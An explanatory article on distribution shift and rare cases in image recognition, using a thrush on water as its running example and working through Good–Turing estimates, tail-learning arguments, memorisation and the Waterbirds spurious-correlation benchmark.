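# Distribution Shift and Rare-Event Testing in Image Recognition: Why Large Animal Datasets Can Fail on Birds on Water

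## What a perception model learns from labelled images, and what distribution shift means

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs a machine-learning model was trained on and the mix it receives in use. In image recognition, the shift may come from a new place, a new season, a different camera, or a familiar animal in an unfamiliar spot. It is a common reason why a model with a high test score makes mistakes in use. It matters to ecologists, who rely on such models to sort many of their wildlife photographs, and to engineers who build vehicles and boats that steer by camera.

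A perception model is a trained model that turns camera or other sensor data into statements about what is present, and sometimes where. For example, a model that recognises birds in camera images might be trained on millions of labelled animals, including every common bird. Its training images show thrushes in trees and on lawns, and plenty of water, nearly always with ducks, gulls or herons on it. If the camera then records a thrush afloat on a pond or a flooded road, the bird looks much as thrushes always do, but we cannot tell from the size of the training set whether the model will recognise it.

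### Labels, classifiers and detectors

A label is the answer paired with a training image, usually a species name, and volunteers often supply the labels for birds. *RealBirdID* (2026) describes how participants on iNaturalist, a citizen-science website, upload observations of wild organisms with their locations and identify them together. Earlier datasets from the site kept only "Research Grade" observations, those on which identifiers agree, so they are biased towards animals that people could identify from the picture. A species label also does not show whether a thrush sat in a hedge or a puddle, so a count of labels cannot show how many thrushes on water a dataset contains.

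In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) assembled nearly 214 million images of 952,257 taxa (species and other named groups). About 151 million came from citizen science and 51.8 million from museum specimens. About 618,000, fewer than three in a thousand, came from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that ecologists fix to trees.

A classifier takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, normally with a confidence score. A detector draws a box around each object and labels it. The wildlife alert system in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) can run single-stage detectors, which locate animals and identify their species in one pass. It can also run two-stage pipelines, in which a general detector called MegaDetector draws boxes around animals, people and vehicles, and a separate classifier then identifies the species from a padded square crop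 around each animal.

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites a large comparison in which classifying crops instead of whole images raised macro-averaged F1 by around 25%. This score counts every species equally and penalises both misses and false alarms. A crop removes much of the scenery, but its padded box still includes the water right around a floating bird. The detector and classifier can also fail separately. If the detector draws no box around a bird, the classifier gets no crop to identify.

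A vision-language model trains on images paired with text. It can then classify a photograph by matching it against written class names, without further training on those classes. Gu and colleagues trained one such model, BioCLIP 2, on their collection. Used this way, it correctly classified 74.9% of images in a test set of North American birds and an average of 53.9% across five camera-trap sets.

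### Training, and what a test score measures

Call an image x and its label y. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong the model f is about that image; in the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to push down the average loss over the n labelled images:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Developers train a perception model by minimising its average error on labelled images, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls empirical risk minimisation. This average is a proxy for the model's average error over everything it could meet. Developers cannot compute that wider average because, as the review *Machine Learning* (2025) explains, nobody knows the distribution p(x, y) from which images and labels come, and only samples from it are available.

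Training error is an average over images, so each situation counts in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose one training image in 100,000 shows a landbird on water. Getting all of these images wrong adds only 0.001 percentage points to a model's training error, so correcting the mistake would barely reduce that error.

To estimate how a model will do on images it has not seen, developers hold back some labelled images as a test set. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split into training and test sets the field's "one simple trick": developers can do anything with the training set, and models are ranked by their scores on the test set. The test score is an average like the one above. It is used to estimate the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over an endless supply of new cases from the same source. According to *The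 Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the score is a valid measure of the expected error if the test images are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough.

Each condition takes some work to meet. Fergus, preparing a test of British wildlife models, found that 1,039 of 21,640 candidate images (4.8%) were already in the training archive, and removed every sequence that contained one. Independent draws are hard to get from camera traps because a fixed camera photographs the same background again and again. Fergus describes earlier work by Beery, Van Horn and Perona in which testing on images from the training cameras substantially overstated accuracy at new locations. A test set of 50,000 images may be large enough to estimate the overall average and still contain no thrush on water.

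Google's SpeciesNet, which names animals in camera-trap images and was trained on more than 65 million images, shows what a good score looks like. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that on test images from held-out camera-trap projects, the model found 99.4% of the images with animals in them. It gave a species-level name 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were right, so it named the correct species for roughly 78 animals in 100. Holding out whole projects is a stricter test than holding out single images, but the figures still describe the animals and settings in those projects. Applying them to next year's images assumes that those images come from the same distribution as the test images. Statisticians call this assumption, together with the assumption that the images are drawn independently, "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

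Estimating a model's accuracy on new images without labelling them would make the assumption easier to check. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for doing this on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted test sets. Most of the methods did well on synthetic corruption, such as added noise, but generally failed on natural shifts. So far, there is no good substitute for labelled pictures of floating thrushes when testing whether a model can recognise them.

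### The main kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift, in symbols, means that p(x, y) in training differs from p(x, y) in use. The joint distribution splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by which of four distributions changes: p(x), the distribution of images; p(y), the distribution of labels; p(y | x), the probability of a label given an image; or p(x | y), the distribution of images with a given label.

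In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns from daytime images and then works at night. A thrush at dusk or in fog is still a thrush, but the model may never have learnt to recognise one in such images. Researchers often simulate these shifts digitally. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) applies 15 common degradations, including blur, noise and weather effects. These change how the whole image looks but not what it contains, so a model could pass all 15 tests and still fail on birds on the pond. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who present a collection of test sets for real-world shifts in *WILDS*, also warn that robustness to corrupted images does not necessarily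 transfer to other kinds of shift.

Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, p(y), while the appearance of each class, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, if a camera is moved from a wood to an estuary in winter, geese might go from rare to half of what it photographs, though they look the same as before. A model trained on images with few geese will tend to identify too few of them at the estuary.

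A third description, in terms of groups, fits the thrush on the flood more naturally. A group is a set of examples that share a label and a setting. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write the training data as a mixture of groups, Σ α_g P_g, and the data in use as the same groups in other proportions, Σ β_g P_g. For birds and water there are four groups (landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land, waterbirds on water), which make up Waterbirds, a widely used test dataset.

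Suppose a model correctly classifies 98% of landbirds on land and 40% of landbirds on water. If one landbird in a thousand is on water, the model's accuracy on landbirds is 97.9%. If a flood puts one in five on water, accuracy falls to 86.4% because the proportions of the two groups have changed, even though the model and the pictures within each group are the same. Koh and colleagues therefore usually judge a model facing this kind of shift by its accuracy on the group where it does worst (worst-group accuracy), which does not depend on those proportions.

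A setting may also be absent from training, so that α_g is zero and β_g is not. For example, there may be no training images of birds on a flooded road. Yang and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, more widespread in real data than the others and harder, because reweighting the training images cannot increase the weight of a group that has no images. Koh and colleagues study a version in which a model is trained on images from some camera traps and tested on images from others. They acknowledge that changed proportions and new settings cannot always be clearly distinguished, since a setting may appear in training only very rarely.

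Two other kinds of shift are concept shift and semantic shift. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, as when ornithologists split one species into two and the same photograph needs a different label. In semantic shift, a class appears that was absent from training. DeepFaune, a European wildlife classifier, has no class for curlew or capercaillie, as Fergus notes, so it cannot name either bird correctly, however clear the picture. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses a newly added class as an example of label shift, whereas Maharana and colleagues call this semantic shift. The thrush in the running example involves neither concept shift nor semantic shift, because its species is among the training classes and its label is correct, but training lacked the combination of thrush and water.

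The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) warns that distribution shift can also lead to unacceptable errors in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many newer systems are built.

### Rare, unseen and impossible inputs, and attacks

A rare case is a situation that can occur in use but is scarce or absent in the training data. Whether it is scarce or absent depends partly on how specifically it is described. Any large collection has many images of birds on water but few of thrushes on water, and it may have none of thrushes on a flooded road at dusk, seen from a car. Every new photograph is unseen if described in enough detail, and models handle most of them, so a lack of training examples is a reason to test but does not by itself show that the model will fail.

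An impossible input is one that cannot arise in use, such as a thrush the size of a lorry. Errors on such inputs do no harm in service, and a test that includes many of them can make a model look better or worse than it is. The flooded road is a possible input, because roads flood and birds land on the water.

Natural rare cases also differ from attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, classifies the ways people deliberately make AI systems malfunction. An attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail, and can present them as often as opportunity allows. The thrush lands on the water for reasons unrelated to the model, at a rate that observers could in principle measure. The term "adversarial" is sometimes applied to natural images too. Yu and colleagues list the test set ImageNet-A under "adversarial" shift,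 although it consists of unaltered photographs that researchers chose because an existing model misclassified them.

### Operating conditions

Engineers narrow the problem by stating the places, weather, light and traffic in which they intend a system to work, which they call its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats the usual definition for driving automation and mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. The international specification ISO 34503 arranges such conditions in a hierarchy. According to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the specification applies mainly to vehicles that drive themselves within limits, since a vehicle that could drive everywhere would have an unlimited domain.

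Under University of York guidance, a vehicle should detect when its stated operating conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by moving to a condition of minimum risk. Developers who cannot show sufficient safety within those conditions may have to restrict them further. The UN rules on automated driving that UN News (2026) reported in June require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must support that claim with simulation, track testing and real-world trials. GlobalAutoRegs has published draft guidance to those rules that covers, among other things, operational design domains.

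Operating conditions are described much more coarsely than the contents of a training set. "Paved roads, daylight, rain, shallow standing water" includes a flooded road and anything floating on it. A vehicle on that road would pass a check that it is within its domain, but its perception model would still have to recognise a thrush in a setting for which it had no training images.

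## How often rare cases appear in a large dataset, and how many a model needs

A photograph of a bird combines a species with a pose, a background, a kind of light, a distance and a camera. Suppose ecologists distinguish 1,000 species, 10 poses, 20 backgrounds, 8 kinds of light, 5 distances and 5 types of camera. The number of possible combinations is the product of these figures:

1,000 × 10 × 20 × 8 × 5 × 5 = 40 million

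Adding weather, with four values (clear, rain, fog and snow), raises the total to 160 million combinations, while each added photograph covers at most one more. The BioCLIP 2 collection has nearly 214 million images, but it spans 952,257 taxa instead of 1,000. At 40,000 combinations per taxon, even without weather, that makes about 38 billion combinations, or roughly 178 for every image. Many of these, such as a penguin perching in a hedge, never occur, but plenty of those that do will have no image.

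Real collections are also very uneven. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that most adjective-noun pairs never occur in LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million captioned images. Some of the missing pairs are nonsense, but ordinary ones such as "tiny seat" are rare or missing too. Driving data is also uneven. When Waymo searched its recordings for unusual situations to build the dataset in *WOD-E2E* (2025), only 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the total, met its criteria. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of the results, which left 0.03% of the total.

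The more finely someone divides the situations, the fewer examples each one contains. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh measured this in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), using recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Sorted by activity alone, 1,533 short recordings from two people fell into 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44 states, and also adding the intensity of movement gave 78 of the 252 possible combinations. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They found the same figure when they sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code.

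These percentages depend on the division as much as on the data. Pal and colleagues also derive a "ceiling" on accuracy from coverage, but their formula only splits total accuracy into accuracy on well-covered and thinly covered states, so the ceiling is low only if the model does badly on the thinly covered ones.

### The chance that a dataset misses a case

Let p be the frequency of a case, meaning the share of images from some source that show it. One random image misses the case with probability 1 − p, and n independent images all miss it with probability

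(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The approximation holds when p is small. It gives these chances of having no example at all:

| Frequency of the case | 1 million images | 10 million images | 100 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 90% | 37% |

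If a rare case makes up a fraction p of images, a dataset needs about 3/p images for a 95% chance of including at least one example. A developer who wants around 100 examples, enough for a rough test, needs about 100/p images.

A single missing case of this kind hardly matters, but there may be very many. If there were 10,000 different cases, each with a frequency of 1 in 10 million, together they would make up one image in 1,000. A dataset of a million images would miss about 9,050 of these cases, and the missing ones would account for about one future image in 1,100. A camera network that takes 100,000 independent pictures a day would record about 90 images of missing cases daily, nearly all showing different cases.

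### Estimating the probability of everything unseen

The formula needs p, and nobody knows p for a case they have never seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and which researchers also credit to Alan Turing, avoids the problem by estimating the total probability of all unseen cases at once. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, give it as

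M ≈ φ₁ / n

where φ₁ is the number of cases that appear exactly once among n samples.

If an ecologist sorts 10,000 independent images by species and setting, and 120 combinations appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next image shows a combination not found in the 10,000 is 120/10,000, or 1.2%. This works because each of the 10,000 images can stand in for a new image and be compared with the other 9,999. Exactly 120 of them show a combination that the others lack, so the share of such images estimates the chance that a new image will show a new combination.

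The estimate does not show which combinations are missing or how many there are, so the 1.2% could be five combinations or five thousand. It rises as the ecologist sorts the photographs into finer categories. It also applies only to the source of the sample, so an estimate from photographs that birdwatchers upload covers only further uploads. The unseen share may be far larger for a camera beside a flooding road.

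Near-duplicate frames make the estimate too low. Suppose the 10,000 images come from a camera that takes ten frames whenever an animal passes, and so record only 1,000 visits. Every combination appears at least ten times, so φ₁ is zero and the estimate is 0%, as if no combinations were missing. If the ecologist counts visits instead, and 120 combinations occur on exactly one visit, the estimate is 120/1,000, or 12%.

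Pananjady and colleagues use a "sticky" sequence, which usually repeats its last value and only occasionally draws a new one, to show how large this error can get. With enough possible values, the true unseen probability stays above three quarters, but the Good–Turing estimate is on average no larger than the chance of a new draw, however small that chance is. They correct for this by removing each sample together with a window of its neighbours before looking for a match. Camera-trap archives contain many bursts of frames from a single visit, and these duplicates make the table above understate the chance of missing a rare case. A million frames from 10,000 independent visits have about a 90% chance of missing a case that occurs on one visit in 100,000, whereas the table gives 0.005% for a million independent images.

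### Where the gaps lie

Phil Koopman (2026), in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, draws on about 30 years of work on self-driving cars to describe several kinds of gap in training data. He pictures the data as points on a plane, with one cluster from dry days and another from wet days.

A damp road after rain lies between the clusters, where the model has little or no data, so it may wrongly treat the road as completely dry or completely wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, where the model has no nearby data to extrapolate from.

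Other gaps are new combinations of familiar objects. Any good driving dataset contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign's pole, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The two scenes contain nearly the same objects but require different behaviour. The thrush on the pond is also a new combination of familiar things, although its correct label is the same in every setting.

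A case can also be an ordinary part of the distribution but too rare to appear in the dataset. Koopman compares this to learning the payouts of the Powerball lottery from a million tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so the chance that the million tickets include a grand-prize winner is about 0.3%, even though most people buy a ticket for that prize. He expects driving to have a "heavy tail", with so many rare events that their combined risk is too large to ignore, as in the example of the 10,000 cases.

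Koopman also counts common things as edge cases if the training data lacks them. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction sites. He also says that any mistake a self-driving car makes without an equipment fault is an edge case by definition. That seems too broad to be useful, because an engineer couldn't use the term to tell missing data from a wrong label or a weak model.

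### How many examples training may need

Even when a dataset includes a rare case, the model still has to learn it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that this is disproportionately hard for rare cases. They wrote the post for Mobileye, which sells driving systems, and end it by recommending the company's Meteor system as a way around the problem. Mobileye therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the mathematics is short enough to check.

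The argument is about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which slightly adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) after each example or small batch. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua imagine a small network trained on a stream of examples. Nine in ten are of one common type, and each of these carries one of two equally correct labels, chosen at random. The rest are rare examples. Each has one fixed label and requires the network to learn a separate direction in its weights.

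If a model trains for T steps on one example per step, a rare example with probability p appears about pT times. Its label never changes, so each appearance pushes the weights the same way along the example's direction, and the pushes add up to a signal of about pT.

Most of the other steps use common examples. Each of these has two equally likely labels, so the best the network can do is give each label a probability of one half. Even then, each example pushes the weights to favor its recorded label. These pushes average zero but do not cancel exactly, so after T steps the weights have moved about √T from where they began, as in a random walk. This movement spreads over d dimensions, where d is the number of values that describe an input, and only about 1/√d of it falls along the rare example's direction. The noise in that direction is therefore about √(T/d).

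Dividing signal by noise gives

pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network learns the example reliably only when this ratio is at least about 1. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

T ≳ 1/(d p²)

For p = 10⁻⁶ and d = 1,000, that is 1/(10³ × 10⁻¹²) = 10⁹, or a billion steps. The example first appears after a million steps on average, but it has to appear about 1,000 times before the signal stands out. In general, it has to appear pT = 1/(dp) times, which comes to 10,000 for a case ten times rarer and just one for a case with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The squared term therefore matters only for cases rarer than about 1 in d. For more common cases, the limit is the roughly 1/p steps it takes for the case to appear.

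The next step is to turn the result for one case into an error rate for the whole tail. Rank the rare cases from most to least common and suppose that the i-th has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1. A smaller β means a heavier tail. If the network has learned every case up to rank i and none beyond it, its remaining error ε is roughly the total probability of the cases beyond i:

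ε ≈ i^(1−β), so i ≈ ε^(−1/(β−1)) and pᵢ ≈ i^(−β) ≈ ε^(β/(β−1))

Putting this pᵢ into the bound on T gives

T ≈ 1/(d ε^(2β/(β−1)))

For a fixed d, the error therefore falls as T^(−(β−1)/(2β)). With β = 2, this is T^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many steps. With β = 1.25, it is T^(−1/10), so halving the error takes 1,024 times as many.

Part of this slowness would remain even without noise, because a network cannot learn cases that have not yet appeared in the data. If it could learn each case from a single appearance, T would be about 1/p instead of 1/(d p²), and the same substitution would give an exponent of (β−1)/β, twice as large. With β = 1.25, halving the error would still take 32 times as much data.

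### How far the argument applies to birds

The construction depends on rare examples that share almost nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow each example's label to be chosen independently at random, so learning one label doesn't help predict another. For birds, this would mean that a thousand images of thrushes on lawns and a thousand of ducks on ponds don't help a model recognize a thrush on a pond.

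In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of CLIP, an early and widely used vision-language model, on photographs whose objects each occurred in the training data but never together. The models had to find the right photograph for a caption, and they did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. The geometric mean of how often each object had appeared separately predicted their success. If one object appears in a million training images and the other in 100, that mean is 10,000, so the rarer object lowers the predicted success for the pair.

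This is good evidence that a model doesn't have to learn every combination separately, but it covers only pairs of objects. Wiedemer and colleagues expect it to extend to an object and its background but haven't shown that it does. They also counted an object as present only if both the caption and an image tagger named it. Captions often leave out what is in the background, so some of the "new" pairs may have been visible in training images.

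Smaller, more controlled experiments gave much worse results. Uselis and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch on images with two labelled attributes, such as the identity and colour of a digit, and withheld some of the combinations. Accuracy was close to 100% on the combinations used in training, but digit recognition fell by around 78% on the withheld ones. Adding up to four times as many images of the same combinations did little to close the gap, but a wider variety of combinations helped. On most of the datasets, accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% only when training covered more than three quarters of the possible combinations. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) suggests that image generators also benefit more from variety.

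Uselis and colleagues also prove that two combinations per species and per setting can be enough for a model to classify all the rest. This holds if the model's internal representation of an image is the sum of one vector for the species and another for the setting, and these vectors are sufficiently independent. With 100 species and 100 settings, 200 combinations would then cover all 10,000. Large pretrained models only partly have this structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) reports that models closer to it did better on unseen combinations. The number of examples of a thrush on water that a model needs therefore depends heavily on how separately it represents the bird and the water.

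The other large assumption is that labels are ambiguous. This is reasonable for driving manoeuvres, because a driver can often merge left or right with equal safety and the recording shows only one choice. But a mallard on a pond has only one correct label. Once a model is nearly certain of that label, training on another mallard barely changes the model, so most of the noise disappears.

Wrong labels can also increase the number of rare examples a network needs. In the same construction, suppose that 1% of the common images have the wrong label, instead of the labels being split evenly between two correct ones. The variance of the pushes falls by a factor of about 25, from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.01. The required number of steps falls by the same factor, from a billion to about 40 million. The network would then need to see the rare case about 40 times, far fewer than 1,000 but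 more than once.

How well a model learns rare classes also depends on the training method. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues compared plain gradient descent with Adam, a common alternative that rescales the adjustment to each weight. In one test on images of handwritten digits, they kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 classes of five images each by copying digits and putting a barcode in the corner. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, while Adam made progress on both the common and the rare classes.

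This happens because plain gradient descent scales each class's adjustment by the class's frequency, while Adam largely removes that scaling. The experiments show that a step count for plain SGD may not apply to models trained another way. They do not refute the signal-to-noise argument, because they measured loss on training images rather than accuracy on new ones, and models learned rare classes slowly even without random sampling.

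### Checking the scaling figures

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla law" for language models as evidence that slow learning is real. They say that error under this law falls as T^(−α), where T is the amount of data and α is below 0.1. They calculate that with α = 0.1, cutting an error rate from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ would take 100^(1/0.1) = 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ times as much data.

The arithmetic is right but the exponent is not Chinchilla's. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, fitted the loss as

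L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). An exponent below 0.1 matches an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found 0.095 for data and 0.076 for model size in a formula with no constant term. Later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the Chinchilla data from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their exponent for data is 0.366, with a constant of 1.82.

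| Source of the exponent | Exponent for data | Extra data for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 0.1 | 10²⁰ times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | about 10²¹ times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 | about 14 million times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | about 290,000 times |

In the last two rows, the cut applies only to the part of the loss that depends on data. The constant remains because no amount of data makes the next word of a text fully predictable. In the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, the data term is about 0.34 at 100 billion tokens. Ignoring model size, shrinking that term a hundredfold lowers the loss from 2.03 to 1.69, only about a sixth. This loss measures how well a model predicts text, so none of these exponents gives the rate at which a car's or a bird classifier's errors would fall.

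A matching exponent also would not show that noise from ambiguous labels is the cause. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts data exponents from two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance, and how much a longer context helps to predict the next word. These predictions closely match measurements on two sets of text. The distribution of rare cases is therefore better evidence for slow learning in the tail than results from language models are.

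### Why a model may have to memorise single examples

If a rare case appears only once in the training data, a model can either fit that example or treat it as a mistake. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model has to fit such examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. For birds, these might be species seen from different angles, in close-up, among leaves or against the sky. The frequencies of the subpopulations have a long tail, so a dataset will contain many of them exactly once.

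Some of these single examples come from subpopulations so rare that another will probably never appear, so memorising them gains almost nothing. Others come from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1 in n, and memorising one of these improves accuracy on future examples from the same subpopulation. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds, so a learner has to memorise both to benefit from the useful ones.

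Feldman defines memorisation of a training example as the probability that a model trained on the full dataset gives the example its recorded label, minus the probability that a model trained without the example does so. If these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.10, the difference is 0.85, and the model has clearly memorised the label.

He works an example with 50,000 training samples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies are proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these single samples does about 7 percentage points worse. The 15% follows from the Good–Turing estimate, by which about 17% of future cases also belong to subpopulations the learner has never seen. On those cases the learner has to guess among ten classes, and it is wrong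 nine times in ten.

Some of the supporting evidence comes from differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect a model and so prevents it from memorising single labels. Feldman cites results in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Private training may also lower accuracy in other ways, so lost memorisation may not explain the whole drop. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a later proof that supports the same conclusion, but says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

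Like the Mobileye argument, Feldman's basic model assumes that rare cases have little in common, but it lets a learner benefit from seeing a case once. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features. This is a reason to be careful about deleting unusual examples when cleaning a dataset. A lone picture of a thrush on a pond looks much like a labelling error, but it may be the only such picture the model gets.

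Keeping the picture helps only if what the model memorises applies to other thrushes on other ponds. Feldman explicitly assumes this and calls it coupling, meaning that a model's prediction on one member of a subpopulation must correlate with its predictions on the rest. If the model has instead learned to recognise the reeds behind that particular bird, it will score just as well in training but be no better at recognising a thrush on another pond.

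## How a classifier comes to treat water as evidence about a bird

Reeds behind a thrush can act as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Researchers also call this a spurious correlation. Water is a much stronger shortcut, because nearly every duck, gull and grebe in a photo collection has water behind it. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) mention a medical case with higher stakes, in which models trained to detect a collapsed lung in chest images came to rely on the chest drain, which doctors insert as a treatment, and so did poorly on untreated patients.

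The standard experiment for birds uses Waterbirds, the dataset with four groups of birds and backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds onto new scenes. Their results are dated, since their networks were small by today's standards and learned from fewer than 5,000 pictures. But the dataset is simple enough to work through by hand, and researchers still use it.

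### How Waterbirds is made

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each with a mask showing which pixels belong to the bird. Sagawa and colleagues cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph from Places, a collection of scenes. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. The waterbirds are seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, and other species such as mallards and grebes. All the remaining species are landbirds, and the model chooses between these two labels.

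In the training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background and 5% on the other one. In the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between land and water. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list the counts:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
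| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 5,794 |

The even split is there to make the rare groups large enough to measure. With the training proportions, the test set would have only about 64 waterbirds on land.

Now take a rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water. On the training images it is right

(3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795 = 95.0%

of the time. Answering "landbird" every time would score only 76.8%, so the background is very informative. But the rule gets all 240 mismatched birds wrong, and on the evenly split test set it scores exactly 50%. A developer who tested it only on images with the training proportions would see a score of 95% and might conclude that it recognises birds.

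### What a trained network gets wrong

A real network does better than this rule because it also learns something about birds. Sagawa and colleagues started with a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained it on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, by minimising the average loss. In slides on the work, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues report error rates of 0.4% for landbirds on land, 21% for landbirds on water, 40% for waterbirds on land and 5% for waterbirds on water.

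They report an average error of 3%. It comes from weighting each group by its share of the training set:

(3,498 × 0.4% + 184 × 21% + 56 × 40% + 1,057 × 5%) / 4,795
≈ (14 + 39 + 22 + 53) / 4,795 ≈ 2.7%

If every picture in the evenly split test set counted equally, the same network's error would be about 13%.

People usually quote the 40% error rate because it belongs to the worst group, but that group is waterbirds on land, such as a duck in a forest. The thrush on the pond is a landbird on water, where the error rate is 21%, still about 50 times the rate for landbirds on land. Yet correcting every error on landbirds on water would raise average accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points.

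These errors also vary between training runs. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Just Train Twice*, report a network with the same average accuracy, 97.3%, but a different pattern of mistakes:

| Group | Background-only rule | Network of Sagawa and colleagues | Network of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 100% | 21% | 26.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 100% | 40% | 27.4% |
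| Waterbirds on water | 0% | 5% | 3.7% |
| Average error, in training proportions | 5.0% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The second network has better worst-group accuracy, 72.6% against 60%, but it is worse on landbirds on water. Someone who cared mainly about that group would therefore pick the wrong network if they chose by worst-group accuracy. Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and got 98.1% accuracy on average and 76.8% on the worst group, so the size of the failure depends a lot on the training settings.

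Some of the error may come from wrong labels. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds in Waterbirds are labeled as waterbirds because of similar species names, and provides a corrected version of the dataset. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks three landbirds, the Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee, as "water". All three names contain "tern", so the cause may be a text search for terns.

 

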